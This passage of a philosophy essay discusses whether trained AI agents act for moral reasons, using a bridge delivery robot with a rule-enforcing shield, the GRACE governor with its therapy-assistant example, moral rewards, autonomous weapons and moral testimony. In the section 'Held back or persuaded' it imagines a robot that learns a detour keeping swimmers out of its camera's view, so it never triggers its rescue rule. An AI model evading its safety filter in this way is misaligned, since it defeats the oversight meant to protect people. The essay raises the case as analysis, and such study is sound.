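The loops are probably easy to fix, but they matter for the claim about justification. In the siren example, every rule the judge taught was valid and every correction was right. The robot has good reasons to sound the siren and to rescue the swimmer, but driving past both people conforms to everything it derives from those reasons. So an agent can learn good reasons one at a time without learning what they support overall.

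### Weights instead of ranks

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give each reason a number instead of a rank. In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. Your promise and the pleasure you would take in the cake are reasons to eat it, each with weight 2. Your niece's hunger, with weight 3, and her pleasure, with weight 2, are reasons to give it to her. But she stole a toy earlier today, which is a reason of weight 3 against giving it to her. Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it.

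Other facts can change these weights without being reasons themselves. If your niece regrets the theft, its weight drops from 3 to 1. If your mother sees how hungry your niece is and releases you from your promise, the promise no longer counts. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so your niece should get it.

The learning method is given the considerations that matter, how they are connected, and a set of cases whose right answers are known. It looks for weights that reproduce those answers. It starts with ten identical sets of weights, scores each set by the number of cases it gets right, and repeatedly combines the better sets and changes some weights at random. After training on 200 cases, it got about 90% of 300 new cases right when there were 50 considerations, and well over 80% when there were 100.

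These cases were synthetic. Alcaraz and colleagues chose weights, used them to calculate the right answers, and then hid the weights from the algorithm. The results therefore show that the algorithm can approximately recover a moral standard of this form from examples, but they don't show that real morality has this form.

Weights can represent how reasons add up. Suppose that rescuing a swimmer has weight 5 and not pushing someone off the bridge has weight 2 per person. The robot should push past one or two people to reach the swimmer but wait if there are three, because their combined weight of 6 is more than 5. If a fixed ranking puts rescue first, rescue has priority however many people are on the bridge, unless somebody teaches the robot a separate rule about crowds. Horty also describes theories in which priorities depend on reasons, which would help, but Baum and colleagues don't use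 them.

The weight-learning method receives only verdicts. Suppose that in every training case your niece is hungry exactly when she would enjoy the cake. Giving her hunger weight 3 and her pleasure weight 2 fits these cases, but so does giving her hunger weight 0 and her pleasure weight 5. An agent with the second set of weights gives her the cake when it should, but it doesn't count her hunger as a reason. A judge who said "because she's hungry" would rule out the second set. Correction with reasons therefore has a considerable advantage for an agent that is meant to act on good reasons, and not merely to reach the right verdicts.

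### Fixed rules and moral rewards

Emery Neufeld and colleagues build a *normative supervisor*, which filters a reinforcement-learning agent's moves using rules that programmers write in advance. Dargasz describes one of their tests, a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which the player may not eat ghosts. The supervisor's rules can also have exceptions and priorities, so it resembles the shield in the bridge world quite closely.

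Dargasz says the difference is that the supervisor imposes a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, whereas her agent bases its decisions on normative reasons and needn't commit to any moral theory. This seems overstated, because "If someone is drowning, rescue them" is the same rule whether a programmer typed it in or a judge taught it. If Neufeld's supervisor contained the two rules for the bridge and the same priority, the robot would have the same reasons in the footnote's sense. The same actions would then be justified, since the definition doesn't require the agent to have learned its reasons.

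Her other arguments are better. She argues that nobody can write down a complete set of moral rules before a robot has encountered the world, and that case-by-case correction makes this unnecessary. She also argues that the supervisor only enforces constraints, so it can stop Pac-Man from eating a ghost but can't make a robot abandon its delivery to help someone.

An agent can learn to act ethically from moral rewards. In a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent receives one reward for its task and another for behaving ethically. An algorithm calculates how much weight the ethical reward needs for the best policy to be ethical. In Dargasz's bridge world, that weight rose from 0.53 to 3.56 when the calculation covered every possible state, including those where the robot is about to complete its delivery and has to turn back for a swimmer.

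Her main objection is that such an agent may change its behaviour at a point that has no moral significance. Suppose a rescue is worth 5, the penalty for pushing someone off a bridge is 1, and driving onto an occupied bridge has a 50% chance of pushing someone off. Rushing to the swimmer then has an expected loss of 0.5. If the swimmer has a 9% chance of drowning during each moment that the robot waits, waiting for one moment has an expected loss of 0.45, so the robot waits. If the chance is 11%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.55, so the robot rushes. Nobody chose the 10% threshold, which follows from numbers that the designers may have chosen for other reasons.

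However, any agent that takes probabilities into account must change its behaviour at some threshold, and Dargasz's agent ignores them. It would risk pushing someone off the bridge to reach a swimmer who had a 0.1% chance of drowning in the next moment. She accepts that an agent should in principle be able to consider the likely outcomes of its actions. Her stronger point is that her agent is easier to correct. If the judge thinks the robot should wait in the hard case, a single correction can reverse an unwanted choice, at least with an update rule that doesn't create loops. With moral rewards, the designers would have to change their values, retrain the agent, and check whether it behaves as they intended.

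### GRACE and the therapy assistant

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to almost any kind of AI agent, including those based on large language models. They object that existing agents use a single opaque policy to decide both what would achieve the agent's goal and what is morally acceptable, so nobody can inspect or correct one decision without the other. GRACE, the Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, separates the two decisions.

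A *Moral Module* uses Horty's logic to list the permissible types of action. The list describes actions in terms such as "protect this information", because moral reasons apply to actions under such descriptions and not to the particular sequences of words a language model might generate. A *Decision-Making Module*, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action that fits the list and serves its goal. A *Guard* checks the action and blocks it if it doesn't fit. Outside the system, a *Moral Advisor* acts as the judge.

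Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with TherapAI, an imaginary therapy assistant, though they don't mean to endorse the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy. TherapAI starts with two rules, the second of which has priority. If information is private, TherapAI should protect it, and if a patient expresses a wish, TherapAI should follow it. The rules contain variables, so the privacy rule can cover a patient's address, diagnosis and present location.

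A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the Moral Module requires the assistant to protect it. The assistant can't call for help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. TherapAI adds a third rule, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above the privacy rule.

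Later the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule defeats the privacy rule but is ranked neither above nor below the rule about wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits TherapAI either to report the risk or to follow the patient's wish. The robot at the bridge would choose at random, but here the Decision-Making Module chooses to call for help because this best fits its goal of providing good therapy. The Guard checks that the number it is about to dial is an emergency number.

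Leaving the choice to the Decision-Making Module is reasonable if the two reasons are equally good. But two rules can also be unranked because nobody has yet corrected the assistant in a case where they conflict. The Moral Module can't distinguish these cases, so it may leave a matter of life and death to whatever best serves the assistant's goal, when a human advisor would have had a firm opinion.

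The list of permissible actions also omits protecting the patient's location. If TherapAI follows the patient's wish and doesn't report anything, it no longer needs to reveal where he is. But the privacy rule stays defeated, because a triggered rule can defeat another even if the agent doesn't act on the first. The formal rules would therefore let TherapAI respect the patient's wish by not intervening and still tell his employer which park he is in.

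The problem with the update rule also affects TherapAI. Jahn and colleagues say that the new rule must rank above every rule triggered in the case the advisor criticized, which in their example was only the privacy rule. Suppose the patient's first message had also said "please call me Sam". That would have triggered the rule about wishes too, although using someone's preferred name is compatible with calling an ambulance. TherapAI would then have ranked reporting above wishes in general, and would have had to report the patient when he later asked it not to intervene.

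Many people would welcome that result, but nobody would have decided on it. The advisor said only that foreseeable harm was a reason to report, and expressed no view about patients who ask to be left alone. If TherapAI ranked the new rule above only the rules that conflicted with it in the first case, the patient's preferred name would not affect whether the assistant later had to override his wishes.

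## Whether a trained agent acts for reasons or only conforms to them

Once the robot at the bridge has learned to put rescue first, it abandons its delivery whenever it detects someone drowning. Baum and colleagues call this justified because the rescue conforms to the reasons the robot has. Gardner and Markovits set stricter standards, which require the robot to rescue the person *because* they are drowning. Some philosophers think no machine can do that, however well it behaves.

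### The sociopathic soldier

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defend this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is about weapons that select and attack targets without a human controller. They raise two objections to such weapons, and a blog post, *should we stop killer robots* (2015), summarises the first. On this argument, a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is *codifiable*, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles. Moral judgement isn't codifiable, so machines can't exercise it.

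Purves and his co-authors draw on other philosophers to support the second premise. John McDowell argued that however carefully you drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral judgement responds to the details of each case without using general principles. Purves's team says much less about the first premise, which they seem to find obvious because programs consist of instructions. The blog post replies that machine learning doesn't require anyone to write down moral principles. The programmers supply rules for finding patterns in sample cases, and any moral principles emerge from training.

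The bridge robot is an awkward case for both sides because nobody writes its moral rules in advance, but it ends up with a ranked list of them, the kind of code McDowell distrusted. He would expect the judge to always find more to correct. A neural network that learns from examples contains no such list, though it is still a finite program. To argue that neural networks can't match moral judgement either, someone would have to claim that no finite program could, which is a much stronger claim than McDowell's.

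The second objection would apply even to a machine whose moral verdicts were as good as ours. To act for a reason, an agent must take something to be a reason. Scanlon says this is largely a matter of having a belief-like attitude that the consideration counts in favour of the action. Mark Schroeder says the consideration must be salient, so that the agent finds itself thinking about it when it thinks about the action. Purves and his co-authors say that artificial intelligence can't have either attitude.

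They support this objection with the example of a soldier who is a sociopath. He never treats the fact that an act would harm somebody as a reason against it, though he isn't cruel. He follows his orders and the laws of war, and kills only legitimate targets. They expect us to be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting sociopaths in large numbers. In their view, an autonomous weapon is like this soldier. They also discuss a racist soldier, who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He acts for a bad reason, whereas the sociopath and the weapon don't act for moral reasons at all.

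Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that the alternative to such weapons is ordinary troops, who are likely to act for the right reasons but sometimes won't. He prefers a machine that can't act for the wrong reason, and thinks only ideal soldiers would be better in this respect. But the machine isn't obviously better than ordinary troops. Suppose that out of every 100 killings, troops carry out 90 for the right reasons and 10 from hatred, while the machine carries out all 100 for no reason. If a killing from hatred is *h* times as bad as one done for no reason, the troops' total is 10*h* and the machine's is 100. The machine is then better only if *h* is more than 10. Young could reply that indifference isn't bad in a machine, but the example of the sociopathic soldier is supposed to show that it is.

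Purves and his co-authors say there is always a moral reason against letting such weapons make life-or-death decisions, but they don't want an absolute ban, because other considerations can outweigh that reason, for example if the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The blog post imagines a soldier who selects the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would attack 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It is hard to believe that the soldier's better reasons could make up for 150 more wrongful attacks.

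They also accept that their objection applies to a landmine that can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it. The discriminating mine would choose whom to kill, and would do so without acting for the right reasons. This is an odd result, because the mine acquires a moral defect by becoming able to spare civilians, though they add that this ability could outweigh the objection.

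### Looking ahead with a model

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that some reinforcement-learning systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons. These *model-based* systems use a model of their environment to predict the possible consequences of each action, and they search through those consequences before acting. A *model-free* system stores only a value for each action in each state, based on how well that action has turned out in the past.

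Suppose a robot can turn left to deliver to the east hut, which earns 10 points, or right to deliver to the west hut, which earns 6. The robot then receives a message that the east hut has closed, so a delivery there is now worth nothing. A model-based robot that can use the message changes the value of that outcome, works out that turning left leads to it, and turns right. A model-free robot stores only the values of the two turns, 10 for left and 6 for right, so it has no outcome to revise. If each wasted trip reduces the value of turning left by a tenth, the robot will make five wasted trips before that value drops below 6.

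Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, explains how this bears on reasons. The model-based robot represents both the fact that turning left leads to the east hut and the value of getting there. Given its goals, these facts count in favour of turning left, and it turns left on the basis of them. The model-free robot learned its values because of what was at the huts, but it has only a habit, since it doesn't represent the huts as outcomes when it chooses.

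A model-free system can still be an agent of a simpler kind. In Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the test for agency is whether a system learns to value outputs as means to later rewards. A reinforcement learner can learn to take an unrewarded step because it makes a later reward available. A supervised learner, which learns from examples labelled with the correct answers, doesn't learn to do this, so on this view it isn't an agent.

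The bridge robot seems not to meet Butlin's criterion for acting for reasons. A table in Dargasz's thesis lists the robot's action values for particular states. In one state, one of the six values is about 1.007 and the other five are within 0.06 of zero. The robot can use such values to choose a move without predicting what will happen next. The moral rules don't supply a prediction either. For example, "If someone is drowning, rescue them" doesn't specify what will happen to the swimmer if the robot drives on.

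But people can also act for a reason out of habit. An experienced lifeguard may dive in as soon as she sees someone struggling, without considering the alternatives, and she still does it because the person is drowning. Butlin's argument gives one way to act for reasons, but there may be others.

A greater difficulty is that, on Butlin's account, a system's reasons depend on its goals. If we gave the bridge robot an excellent model but rewarded it only for deliveries, it could predict that the swimmer would drown, but this fact wouldn't give it a reason to do anything. Similarly, the sociopathic soldier plans ahead and acts for many reasons, but none of them are moral. Butlin's argument therefore answers the claim that machines can't act for any reason, but it doesn't establish that they can act for moral reasons.

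Dung doubts even the first point. He thinks Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which doesn't amount to acting for reasons in the traditional sense. When you reach for a cup, your brain may calculate the results of various movements in a way you can't access. Those calculations aren't your reasons for reaching in a particular way. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. A system with beliefs can combine them with different motives and revise them in light of evidence. He thinks some current or near-future model-based systems may have beliefs in this sense.

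He presents these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. The reflection condition probably isn't. A dog that runs to the door because it hears its owner's car seems to be acting for a reason, although it can't ask itself whether the reason is good.

### Whether a moral agent must feel anything

Another possible obstacle is that machines may not be conscious. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) lists Purves and his co-authors among those who think moral judgement requires *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning there is something it is like to be in a certain state. She argues that an entity without phenomenal consciousness could still act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The entity would need the ability to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and she argues that none of these requires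 phenomenal consciousness.

On the standard theory, intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler's example of a belief is Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country. Having this belief doesn't feel like anything to Kaitlyn, but she relies on it when she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich. Semler's example of a desire is Thea's wish for a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. Thea may feel satisfied when she gets the marker, but that feeling isn't part of wanting it.

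One could object that Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious people, so even if some of their beliefs and desires have no feeling attached, it doesn't follow that something that never felt anything could have any. Semler makes a better argument in her survey of theories of belief. According to the leading theories, a belief is an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour that we can interpret, or a state with the right causes and effects. None of these requires consciousness. Anyone who wants to exclude unconscious machines from moral agency therefore has to reject all of these theories or explain why moral agency requires more than beliefs and desires of this kind.

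This wouldn't make the bridge robot a moral agent. Semler thinks toddlers can act but aren't moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. She suggests that having a concept may require being able to recombine it. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. The bridge robot can use its two labels only to trigger its two rules, one about people in the water and one about people on the bridge. It can't combine the rules into the thought that pushing somebody off the bridge would drown them.

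Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, point out that a machine with feelings might have moral standing, so we would have to worry about creating it to do our bidding. They think we will have serious difficulty programming machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious.

### A reward that learning cannot change

An agent might act for reasons and still not be responsible for what it does. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that this is true of every agent with a reinforcement-learning architecture. For example, an agent that gets 10 points for cheese and none for grapes may choose grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where each is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese.

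If the reward function favours bad actions over good ones, the agent can't knowingly and competently choose the good ones. It can't learn to do so either, because learning means getting better by the standard that the reward function sets. Sripada concludes that the agent isn't morally responsible for its bad actions. Unlike some older arguments against responsibility, his doesn't need to assume that the laws of nature determine everything we do. He also thinks that humans may be reinforcement learners, in which case we aren't responsible for our actions either.

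Sripada considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable. A second reward function could teach the agent to change the first one, but then the second would be fixed. Another option draws on Bayesian learning, in which people revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. With enough evidence, they can reach accurate beliefs from almost any starting point, so perhaps an agent could also arrive at good aims. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to an agent's policy, which learning does change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for scoring beliefs, which evidence doesn't change.

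His argument is weaker for agents that can acquire new aims. He allows that someone may come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he enjoyed watching them with his father and friends. In this case, only a tendency to become attached to things through good company and displays of athleticism is fixed. The same tendency might have led him to care about a lifeboat crew. The tendency doesn't seem good or bad in itself, and it is less obvious that someone who starts with it could never knowingly choose to do good.

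There is also a practical reason to blame machines, whether or not they deserve it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes about whom to attack, so it would be useful if they could interpret and respond to human blame. The bridge robot does something like this when it changes its rules after the judge objects.

The bridge robot is also an apparent counterexample to Sripada's claim about what agents can choose. Its reward is for deliveries, so by that claim it should never knowingly and competently choose to rescue someone instead. After a few corrections it does, although its reward hasn't changed. Sripada could reply by drawing on his example of an agent that aims only at its own interest. This agent concludes through moral reasoning that it shouldn't deceive people, but the conclusion doesn't motivate it. He could say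 that the bridge robot's rules likewise don't motivate the part of it that pursues rewards, and that the shield overrides that part. Whether the robot itself chooses the rescue then depends on whether the shield's reasons are the robot's own.

### Held back or persuaded

Suppose two guests at a party are too drunk to drive. The host hides the first guest's car keys. She tells the second guest that he might kill somebody, and he decides to walk home. Neither guest drives, both times because driving would be dangerous. But only the second guest acts for that reason. The first would have driven, and the danger was the host's reason for stopping him.

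Baum and colleagues say that their shield "binds the agent to actions that conform with recognized normative reasons", a description that fits the first guest. The policy that the robot learned from delivery rewards may still give the highest value to driving onto an occupied bridge, but the shield prevents the robot from choosing that move. If we identify the agent with this policy, the moral reason restrains the agent from outside.

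However, the rules and the shield are also part of the robot, and people's reasons can work as filters too. A vegetarian reading a menu may skip the steak without considering it, then choose whichever other dish sounds best. Her moral reason only removes options, but it is still her own reason rather than an outside restraint. It also matters little that engineers could remove the shield without changing the delivery policy, since a brain injury can remove a person's inhibitions and leave his appetites intact.

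A better test is whether the agent tries to get around the filter. The first guest may look for a spare key, but the vegetarian doesn't look for a restaurant that won't tell her what is in the soup. Suppose a rescue delays the robot by 12 moves and one crossing in four has a swimmer, so rescues add an average of 3 moves per crossing. A detour that keeps the water out of its camera's view would add only 2. If the robot learns its route from rewards for speed while the shield is running, it will learn to take the detour. It will then conform to its rules on every trip because it will never detect a swimmer.

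This can't happen in the original bridge world, where the robot receives the labels wherever it goes, but it could happen wherever the robot's movements affect what it can detect. The robot would then resemble a different kind of sociopath from the soldier, who Purves and his co-authors assume can't appreciate moral reasons. They mention evidence that some psychopaths recognise moral facts but aren't moved by them. Similarly, the robot's rules count a drowning person as a reason for a rescue, but its route planning treats rescues as delays.

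In GRACE, the extension of this design that includes the therapy assistant, the filter surrounds an agent that may be a large language model. If the Guard blocks an action the model has chosen, the model is in the position of the guest without his keys. But the model might also have chosen to call an ambulance because the patient was in danger, even if no rule required it. We can't tell from the rules whether the model acts for reasons or only conforms to them. To inspect and correct the assistant, it may be enough to treat the whole system *as if* it were a moral agent.

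### Waiting and rescuing

The shield's role also depends on the duty. When someone is on the bridge, the shield removes the move that would push them off, and the delivery policy chooses from the remaining moves. The robot idles instead of wandering away because it still has a package to deliver. Similarly, a pedestrian who lets an ambulance pass stays at the kerb because she wants to cross, but the ambulance is still her reason for staying off the road.

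But a duty to refrain can also have no effect on what an agent does. Suppose the delivery policy has learned that collisions slow it down, so it would wait for people on the bridge anyway. The shield then removes a move that the robot wasn't going to make. Similarly, most people don't need a reason to keep them from killing someone on a given day. Engineers could test whether the robot waits because of its moral rule by running the same situation in a simulation with the shield switched off. If the robot still waits, the rule made no difference. By the definition of Baum and colleagues, its waiting is justified whether or not the rule made a difference.

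Rescuing someone requires the robot to act, not just refrain from acting, and in Dargasz's version it has a separate network for this. The label for a drowning person triggers the rescue rule, which gives control to this network. The network has learned to get people out of the water, and it steers the robot to the drowning person. This is fairly close to what Mantel requires for acting for a reason, although the competence is very narrow.

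The delivery policy still doesn't respond to the reason for the robot's action. Similarly, when an airline co-pilot takes over the controls to make an emergency landing, the captain may think they should have flown on, but this doesn't show that the crew landed for no reason. If a crew can act for a reason that moves only one of its members, a robot can act for a reason that only one of its parts responds to. This is harder to say of a robot that only refrains, because no part of it has learned to aim at keeping people safe.

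### Right acts and fitting responses

Designers could give the robot a moral reward, so that the policy that plans its route also aims at rescuing people. Knoks and Slavkovik examine such designs. In their terms, the donor moved by the doctors' brown eyes may do the *right* thing, but the donation isn't a *fitting* response.

They then apply both terms to a reinforcement learner with a moral reward function. An action in a given state is right if it belongs to the optimal policy, the one that maximizes the moral reward, and choosing that action is fitting for the same reason. This removes the difference their example was meant to illustrate. Two agents might donate in exactly the same states, one because its network responds to people dying and the other because its network responds to brown eyes. If a policy is just a mapping from states to actions, they have the same policy, so both respond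 fittingly or neither does. Telling them apart would require looking at how each agent arrives at its actions.

The first test case is a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that teaches Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. One policy learns from the ordinary game, which gives 10 points for a dot, 500 for finishing all the dots and 200 for eating a scared ghost, and takes away 500 for colliding with a ghost that isn't scared. A second policy learns from demonstrations of good behaviour. An algorithm estimates which rewards would explain the demonstrations, and gives eating ghosts a weight of about −0.97. A third component, the orchestrator, selects which policy to follow at each moment, and the designers can adjust how much it favours points over sparing ghosts.

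Knoks and Slavkovik object that this system has no moral reward function. The rewards estimated from the demonstrations mix the aims of the game with penalties that are supposed to be moral, so the second policy isn't purely moral. They conclude it is unclear how to describe any of Pac-Man's actions as morally right or wrong. By their standard, we can't yet ask whether Pac-Man spares the ghosts for a moral reason.

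They prefer a recent design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which has a separate reward function for each of several values. The values are strictly ranked, and the agent maximizes the reward for the highest value first, then the next, and so on. Because there are several rewards, one can at least talk about different moral reasons. But the ranking never changes, whereas most philosophers think that the relative importance of two moral considerations can vary between situations. The design also counts the agent's own objective, "achievement", as an ethical value. Unless achievement is ranked last, the agent will sometimes put its own objective before a moral value.

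If achievement is ranked last, the agent chooses whichever of the morally best policies is most useful for its task. The shield is meant to have much the same effect, but here the moral rewards also influence how the agent plans its route. If its training penalized every drowning, including those it didn't see, the robot would have no incentive to keep the water out of view. It would be more like the second guest at the party than the first. But it might have no explicit rule that a drowning person is a reason for a rescue, and a judge who wanted to know why it had turned back could examine only its rewards and behaviour.

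## Whether being taught a reason is enough to be justified in acting on it

Aristotle says in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that writing a sentence correctly by chance, or because somebody else says what to write, does not make a person a grammarian. A grammarian writes correctly through their own knowledge of grammar. The robot at the bridge is somewhere between following instructions and acting from its own knowledge. Nobody prompts it when it finds a swimmer in trouble, but it turns back only because a judge once told it that it should have rescued somebody, and why.

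### Learning by doing

Aristotle holds that a correct sentence is good whatever the writer had in mind, but that someone acts as a just person does only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a stable character. He thinks knowledge matters least of the three. He compares people who discuss ethics without practising it to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but ignore the instructions.

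The other two conditions come from practice, since people become just by doing just acts. Aristotle argues that this is not circular, because someone who is not yet just can still do what a just person would do, though not in the same spirit. A small girl may share her sweets only because her father insists. After enough practice, she shares them because the other child has none, even when her father is out of the room.

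Burnyeat (1980) explains in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* that a girl may believe her father when he tells her that sharing is good, but she hasn't really learned it until she values sharing for itself and enjoys it. *The acquisition of virtue in Aristotle*, which discusses Burnyeat's essay, separates knowing what is right ("the that") from knowing why it is right ("the because"). Sorabji, another scholar of Aristotle, argues that this kind of training isn't mindless, because the learner has to assess each situation and see what it calls for.

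The bridge robot learns very differently. Its judge reports only breaches of duty, so its rules change when it does something wrong and stay the same however many rescues succeed. In Dargasz's version, practice does improve the network that carries out rescues, but rescuing is a skill, like grammar. The robot comes closest to having a stable character, because its learning procedure never deletes a rule.

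Enjoyment, at least, can't be necessary for justification. A lifeguard who hates cold water but dives in because a child is drowning is as justified as a colleague who loves the job. Aristotle allows that an act can be just even if the person who does it isn't, so his conditions are a better guide to good character than to justified action.

### Sam's suit

Philosophers disagree about whether adults should rely on moral *testimony*, which means settling moral questions by taking somebody else's word. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses the case of Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake. He believes it would be good to save the child, but doing so would ruin his expensive new suit, and he can't decide whether to do it. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does.

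Most people feel that something is wrong with relying on *pure* moral testimony, which is a moral verdict given without reasons. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) attributes this to a lack of understanding. Even if the testimony lets you know what you ought to do, you may have no idea why. Suppose you give your customers the right change only because somebody told you that it was right. Your motives may be better than those of Kant's merchant, who is honest out of self-interest, but you aren't responding to the reasons that make the action right. Hills concludes that your action is right but has no moral worth.

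Sliwa thinks the problem with Sam is his ignorance, not his phone call. Someone who can't see that a child's life matters more than a suit is like a severely colour-blind person, who should trust almost anybody else about colours. If Sam had relied on his own judgement, he would have taken a serious risk of getting it wrong. In more ordinary cases, asking for advice seems admirable. For example, Susan worries that her friends are bullying a new classmate, but she knows she may be biased in their favour, so she asks somebody else. Sliwa adds that recognising unfairness may be like reading an X-ray, which people learn partly by asking more experienced colleagues.

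Hills accepts that some people would do better to follow instructions. Someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't imitate a temperate person who drinks exactly one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about credit. Sam knew that the child was drowning and already saw this as a reason to jump in. His friend told him only that this reason outweighed his concern for the suit. Sam deserves little praise for the rescue because he needed to be told this, but being told doesn't seem to make the rescue unjustified. The robot is in a similar position when the judge teaches it to rank rescue above waiting.

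### "Because she was drowning"

When the robot first drives past a swimmer, the judge tells it, "You should have rescued her, because she was drowning." This is more than Sam's friend told him. Sliwa thinks that such testimony can teach people why an act is right or wrong. If I tell you that what you are about to do is wrong because it is cruel, you can learn from me both that it is wrong and why.

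Hills would reply that understanding requires a set of abilities, which people usually have to develop through practice. Someone who understands why she should rescue a swimmer can follow an explanation of why and give one in her own words. She can use the fact that somebody is drowning to conclude that she should rescue them and, given that conclusion, identify the fact as the reason for it. She can also do both in similar cases.

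The robot can do some of this. Its rule links the label for drowning to the duty to rescue, and a simple program could look up the rule and print the reason. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* suggests that Sam might not know what to do if a short adult were drowning instead of a child, or if his suit were old and cheap. The robot would handle both changes, because its label covers anybody in the water and it has no suit. But the designers decided what the label covers. If a hut on the shore catches fire with somebody inside, the robot can't work out from its rule about swimmers that it should help.

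Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, treat this kind of failure as a sign that someone still depends on an informant. They describe a union member who accepts a colleague's word that solidarity is a reason to strike now, although she can't see why it should outweigh the other considerations. In their view, she can still strike *for* that reason. Hills agrees that she can know the reason but denies that she can act for it.

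Jones and Schroeter seem right about the union member, but perhaps only because she can see that solidarity is relevant to strikes. If her colleague had said "because it's Thursday", she might have gone on strike because she trusted him, but Thursday would hardly have been her reason. The robot can't tell a reason like solidarity from one like Thursday. A judge could teach it to wait on Thursdays as easily as to rescue swimmers, if the designers had supplied a label for Thursdays.

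A child who hears the judge's sentence can connect it with what she knows about breathing, fear and death. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* calls testimony *cooperative* when the hearer's own background beliefs play a significant part in what she learns, and argues that such testimony can be a source of understanding. Hills (2019) similarly distinguishes *transmission*, which results in second-hand knowledge, from *propagation*, which results in first-hand knowledge. The judge's sentence could therefore give the child first-hand knowledge even if the robot, hearing the same words, learned only a rule.

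Still, a rule may be enough for justification. Baum and colleagues, Lord and Gardner all set conditions that an agent could meet without being able to explain its reason or apply it to burning huts. If a passer-by turns an unconscious stranger onto his side because she learned on a first-aid course that he might otherwise choke, she is justified even if she couldn't say how the position helps. Hills could reply that the gap in her understanding is medical, whereas the robot's is moral. But if people had to understand morality before they were justified in acting on good advice, Sam would be unjustified in saving the child.

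### Learning a rule from examples

Children often have to learn moral rules without anyone stating them. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that children could do this rationally, even from limited and ambiguous evidence, by using the *size principle*, which also seems to play a part in how people learn words. According to this principle, examples that fit both a narrow rule and a broad one support the narrow rule more strongly, because if the broad rule were correct, some examples would probably have fit only that rule.

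A child watches the judge at the bridge correct five robots, each for pushing somebody into the water. The judge might be enforcing a narrow rule against pushing people in, or a broad rule that also forbids leaving them there. Under the narrow rule, all five corrections are certain to be for pushing. If half of all corrections under the broad rule would be for leaving somebody in the water, the chance that all five would be for pushing is 1 in 32. If the child at first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 97% sure of the narrow one.

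A single correction would support the narrow rule by only two to one, or 67%, but people seem to need only one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) describes an experiment from the 2016 paper in which participants saw one sample violation of a rule, where somebody intentionally caused an outcome. From this, they inferred that the rule was *act-based*, meaning it prohibits causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen.

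One explanation is that people have an innate bias towards act-based rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have learned to expect such rules because most rules they know are act-based. If nine out of ten rules the child has met were act-based, she should start by favouring the narrow rule by nine to one. One correction for pushing then raises the odds to eighteen to one, or a probability of about 95%.

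In *Rational rules*, Nichols uses the same approach to explain how people come to believe that whatever a set of rules doesn't forbid is allowed. The bridge robot's designers built this principle in instead of having the robot learn it, so its shield lets it drive past anyone until the judge objects.

The child's reasoning shows how a learner can be rational and still be wrong about morality. If the judge cares only about pushing, the child has correctly worked out the judge's rule. But she ought to help people who are drowning, and her evidence has made her almost certain that she needn't. (If she knows that nobody fell in while she was watching, she should be less confident, because the judge had no chance to object to someone failing to help.) Huckleberry Finn similarly had good evidence of what his society's rules were, but no such evidence that they were right.

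Agreement among many people might provide better evidence. In several experiments reported in Ayars and Nichols's *Rational learners and metaethics*, people used consensus to infer whether a moral claim was universally true. This inference is reasonable if people reached their views independently. But if one judge trains twenty robots, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the judge's own opinion.

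Peter Railton defends the related view that moral intuitions can reflect what people have learned from experience. Such learning could provide a different kind of evidence, since a boy who pushes his sister into a pond can see how frightened she is, whether or not an adult objects. The robot has no comparable way to discover errors in what it has learned, so its moral education depends almost entirely on the judge.

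### A consistent judge with a bad rule

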